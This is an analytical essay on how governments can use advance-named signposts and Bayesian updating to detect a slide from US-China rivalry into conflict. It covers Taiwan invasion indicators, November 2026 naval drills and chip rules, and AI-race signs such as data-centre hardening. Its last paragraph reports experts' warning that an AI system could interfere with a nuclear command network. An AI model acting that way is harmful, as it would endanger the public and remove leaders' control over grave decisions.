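One test of *AI 2027* is whether Chinese AI companies are still competing freely in March 2027. The test is useful because it has a date and outsiders can see the result. Governments need more tests like it to notice a slide from managed rivalry into conflict while they can still respond.

### What makes a sign informative

A *signpost* is an observable event, named in advance, that is more likely in one state of relations than in another. For example, analysts can observe the cancellation of a summit, but not Beijing losing patience. They have to name the event beforehand because almost anything can look like a warning after a scare. In August the political scientist Ian Bremmer warned that the calm between the United States and China might be ending (summarised in GZERO Media 2026). Since then the two governments have extended their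 truce and Washington has tightened its chip rules, so both Bremmer's supporters and his critics could claim that events had proved them right.

The event also has to be much more likely when rivalry is turning into conflict than when it is still managed. The presence of Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan doesn't meet this condition, because Taiwan's defence ministry detected some on 29 of the 30 days in November 2026 (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*).

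Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a slide to conflict has begun, and that a certain sign appears 60 per cent of the time if it has and 20 per cent of the time if it hasn't. In 1,000 such cases, the sign would appear in 60 of the 100 slides and 180 of the 900 calm cases. An analyst who sees the sign should therefore raise the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, because 60 of the 240 cases with the sign are slides. The calculation is quicker with odds. The sign is three times as likely during a slide, so the starting odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

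A second sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 50 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If extra ships and extra aircraft are both part of one naval exercise, counting them as two signs exaggerates the danger.

A missing sign also lowers the estimate. If the first sign doesn't appear, the estimate falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. It falls much further when the missing sign is hard to avoid. If an invasion had a 90 per cent chance of involving visible mass mobilisation, and there was only a 1 per cent chance of such mobilisation without an invasion, seeing none would cut a 10 per cent estimate of invasion to about 1 per cent.

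### How analysts use lists of signs

Western intelligence agencies began using lists of indicators systematically during the Cold War to watch for Soviet aggression, according to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* also includes the technique. Pherson Associates, a firm that trains analysts, defines an indicator in its *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012) as a set of events "whose joint occurrence would be very unlikely" without the thing it indicates. So a list is mostly useful as a whole, because a single item on it may mean little.

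*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a short guide to the method, tells analysts to write a separate list of indicators for each possible outcome and review the lists regularly. Colleagues who disagree can then argue about shared criteria instead of each other's judgement. But nobody knows how much the method improves forecasts. RAND found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to assess whether such structured techniques improve analysis.

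A list of warning signs can mislead the people who use it. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack, and *Clues to a conflict* (2024) reports that the KGB looked for signs such as blood donation campaigns, mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of works of art. Moscow asked its officers in London to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, later said that colleagues who didn't believe an attack was coming reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB had no comparable list of signs that the West was not planning a war.

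### Published lists for Taiwan and for AI

John Culver, who spent 35 years at the CIA, lists the signs of a coming invasion of Taiwan in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022). He argues that an invasion would be too big to hide. He expects China to step up missile production at least a year ahead, stop discharging soldiers six to twelve months ahead, and halt most training to repair equipment three to six months ahead. It would order national mobilisation, for the first time since 1979, at least three or four months before the fighting. Officials would then commandeer ferries, trains and aircraft, and field hospitals would appear near the ports.

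Culver's economic signs include tighter controls on money leaving China, stockpiles of medicine and key technology, a halt to exports such as critical minerals, and travel restrictions on important workers. In 2025, Beijing imposed controls on rare earths and reportedly advised AI researchers to avoid the United States. These steps resembled two of the signs, but neither led to an invasion.

Culver's list would also give much less warning of a blockade, a customs quarantine or the seizure of a small island, all of which he considers possible. *The Taiwan scenarios 2*, from the Australian think tank publication *The Strategist*, starts with signs common to every kind of attack. Beijing would probably claim that Taiwan had crossed a red line, and cyberattacks would increase. Forces might then move beyond their usual areas in a seemingly routine exercise while fuel and ammunition built up near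 the ports.

Moore's reading in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard* is more alarming, with 11 of 13 indicators favouring action in the near term. But these indicators are strategic, political and military considerations that might influence Xi's decision, and they can favour an attack for years without one taking place. Culver's indicators are preparations for war, which cost money and disrupt ordinary life, so a government that isn't planning a war has little reason to make all of them at once.

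Lists of warning signs for AI rivalry are much less developed. In August, CNAS advised Washington to build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, which suggests CNAS thinks the government lacks one. Predd and colleagues built their crisis exercise around an event that would mark progress toward transformative AI, but they were testing how officials react, not compiling a list of warning signs.

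Naval analysis offers a good model for a list of warning signs. In August, the Indo-Pacific Studies Center's *Chinese Military Power* (2026) suggested that China's coast guard might be setting up a permanent patrol zone east of Taiwan. It said that a second documented change of ships in August or September, with no break in the patrol, would confirm this, and that a return to the Taiwan Strait alone would count against it. Connell's later figures include coast guard patrols in Taiwan's eastern waters on 12 and 30 November, with no incursions reported between 13 and 29 November. That looks more like repeated visits than a permanent patrol, unless some ships went unreported.

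### Mixed signals in November 2026

In early November, China's navy and coast guard massed more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific without announcing an exercise. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese security official who said the deployment was larger than China's last named exercise around Taiwan, Justice Mission 2025. He thought its scale suggested that China was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific.

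The same events have a calmer explanation. China called its aircraft carrier's part in them routine, and it normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is better. Yang (2026) concludes in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* that the surge was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise. Connell counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27 per cent fewer than in November 2025. A navy also has to practise a blockade if its leaders want the option, even if they have no plan to use it.

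Taiwan detected an average of only four Chinese aircraft a day in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and none on 28 November, when it held local elections. Beijing can evidently reduce this kind of pressure for diplomatic reasons, so a low count doesn't prove that it has become less hostile.

Washington also sent mixed signals. On 16 November it issued the rule on rented chips, which also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Beijing condemned the rule the next day, hours before Trump was due to arrive, and promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later.

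Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology just before summits. If so, a new chip rule before a summit is weak evidence of a slide into conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington would tighten the rules before a summit 80 per cent of the time under managed rivalry and 90 per cent of the time during a slide. The new rule then raises a 10 per cent estimate of a slide only to about 11 per cent. Suppose also that summits go ahead 90 per cent of the time under managed rivalry but 60 per cent of the time during a slide. If the summit goes ahead, the estimate then falls to about 8 per cent, so the two events together are slightly reassuring.

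The rule's origins also make it look less like an attempt to wreck the talks. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the AI talks with China. The Commerce Department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. In September, Bessent kept chip controls out of his proposal for AI incident alerts (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The administration seems to treat chips and accidents as separate matters.

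### Ten signposts and their readings

"Unclear" in the table means that public evidence is too thin for a judgement, which is different from a sign that all is calm.

| Signpost | State it favours | How it could mislead | Reading in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning on the AI incident channel goes unanswered | Covert conflict or war | Nobody may be on duty yet | Unclear: no published staff or procedures in mid-November (EconoTimes) |
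| Either government cancels leaders' meetings without a new date | Covert conflict or war | China cut military talks in 2022 and later restored them | Quiet: Trump and Xi met on 19 November (Xinhua) |
| The trade truce ends and suspended controls return | Decoupling | A brief lapse may be a bargaining tactic | Quiet: both sides agreed to keep the truce, which runs to 10 January (BigGo Finance) |
| Washington tightens chip rules again | Decoupling | Trump often does this before summits | Present: rule of 16 November (Reuters) |
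| Companies suddenly stockpile chips or memory | War | They also stock up before new export rules | Unclear: Epoch AI expected China's stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026 |
| Laboratories suddenly harden or scatter their data centres | Mutual sabotage deterrence or war | Scarce electricity also scatters data centres | Unclear: the UAE is considering underground sites, but because of Iran, according to Tom's Hardware |
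| A government publicly threatens a named AI project | Mutual sabotage deterrence | The threat may be for voters at home | Unclear: US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models but threatened no attack |
| Chinese forces rehearse a blockade | War | Drills are common in calm weather | Present but ambiguous (AsiaOne; Yang) |
| China mobilises civilians and commandeers ships | War | Provinces hold mobilisation drills, partly for natural disasters | Quiet in March, when US intelligence saw no current plan to invade in 2027 |
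| Intruders damage networks instead of only watching them | Covert conflict | Ordinary faults look like sabotage | Quiet in public: Volt Typhoon's intrusions continue, with no reported damage |

The chip rule and the blockade drills are the two signs clearly present, but they are also the two most likely to appear in an ordinary year of rivalry. Overall, the signs give analysts little reason to greatly change their initial estimates of the risk of conflict. The next sign with a set date is the truce's expiry on 10 January.

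A slower change in Taiwan's politics doesn't fit the table. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won 10 of 22 top local posts on 28 November, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028. A win might strengthen the belief in Beijing that peaceful unification is out of reach. That belief would be a possible cause of war, but it wouldn't show that China is preparing one.

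### What secrecy hides

The four unclear readings all concern AI, which is much harder to watch than ships, summits or tariffs. Secrecy also makes missing signs much less informative. Suppose a government would move its best AI laboratory to a hidden site if, and only if, it was preparing for conflict. If foreign intelligence has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing the move, seeing nothing lowers a 10 per cent estimate to about 8 per cent, whereas seeing no mobilisation lowered it to 1 per cent in the earlier example. Culver also expects Washington to publish what it learns about an approaching invasion, as it did almost four months before Russia invaded Ukraine. A government that discovers a hidden AI project has more reason to keep quiet, because an announcement might reveal how it found out.

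Increased secrecy can be a sign of escalation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. If Chinese companies stopped releasing model weights, American analysts might draw a similar conclusion, though a company may also keep its weights private to make more money.

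### Defence that looks like preparation for attack

Observers can't tell the purpose of a defensive step from the step alone, just as they can't with a network intrusion. A government may harden its data centres because it plans to attack and expects retaliation, or because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments each start with a 10 per cent estimate that the other is preparing for conflict. Each also assumes that the other is three times as likely to harden its AI programme against attack if it is preparing for conflict. China moves its best AI researchers to a guarded site because it fears sabotage. Washington raises its estimate to 25 per cent and hardens its own data centres. Beijing sees that, raises its estimate to 25 per cent and scatters its chips. Washington then raises its estimate to 50 per cent, although neither government has planned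 an attack. Washington should have barely changed its estimate at this last step, because China was responding to the American hardening and would probably have scattered its chips whether or not it was preparing for conflict.

Something like this may have happened in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The KGB was already looking for signs of an attack, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared a real strike.

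Governments can make defensive steps less alarming by announcing them in advance. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. They are open around the clock and carry notices of missile tests, among other things, so that the other side doesn't mistake a launch for an attack. The AI channel could carry similar notices, for example that a laboratory is moving its chips because of a power shortage. A government planning an attack could lie, but it would lose some credibility if inspectors or satellites later exposed the lie.

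These signs help little in a sudden crisis. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese specialists that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Officials would probably fall back on what they already believed about the other side.
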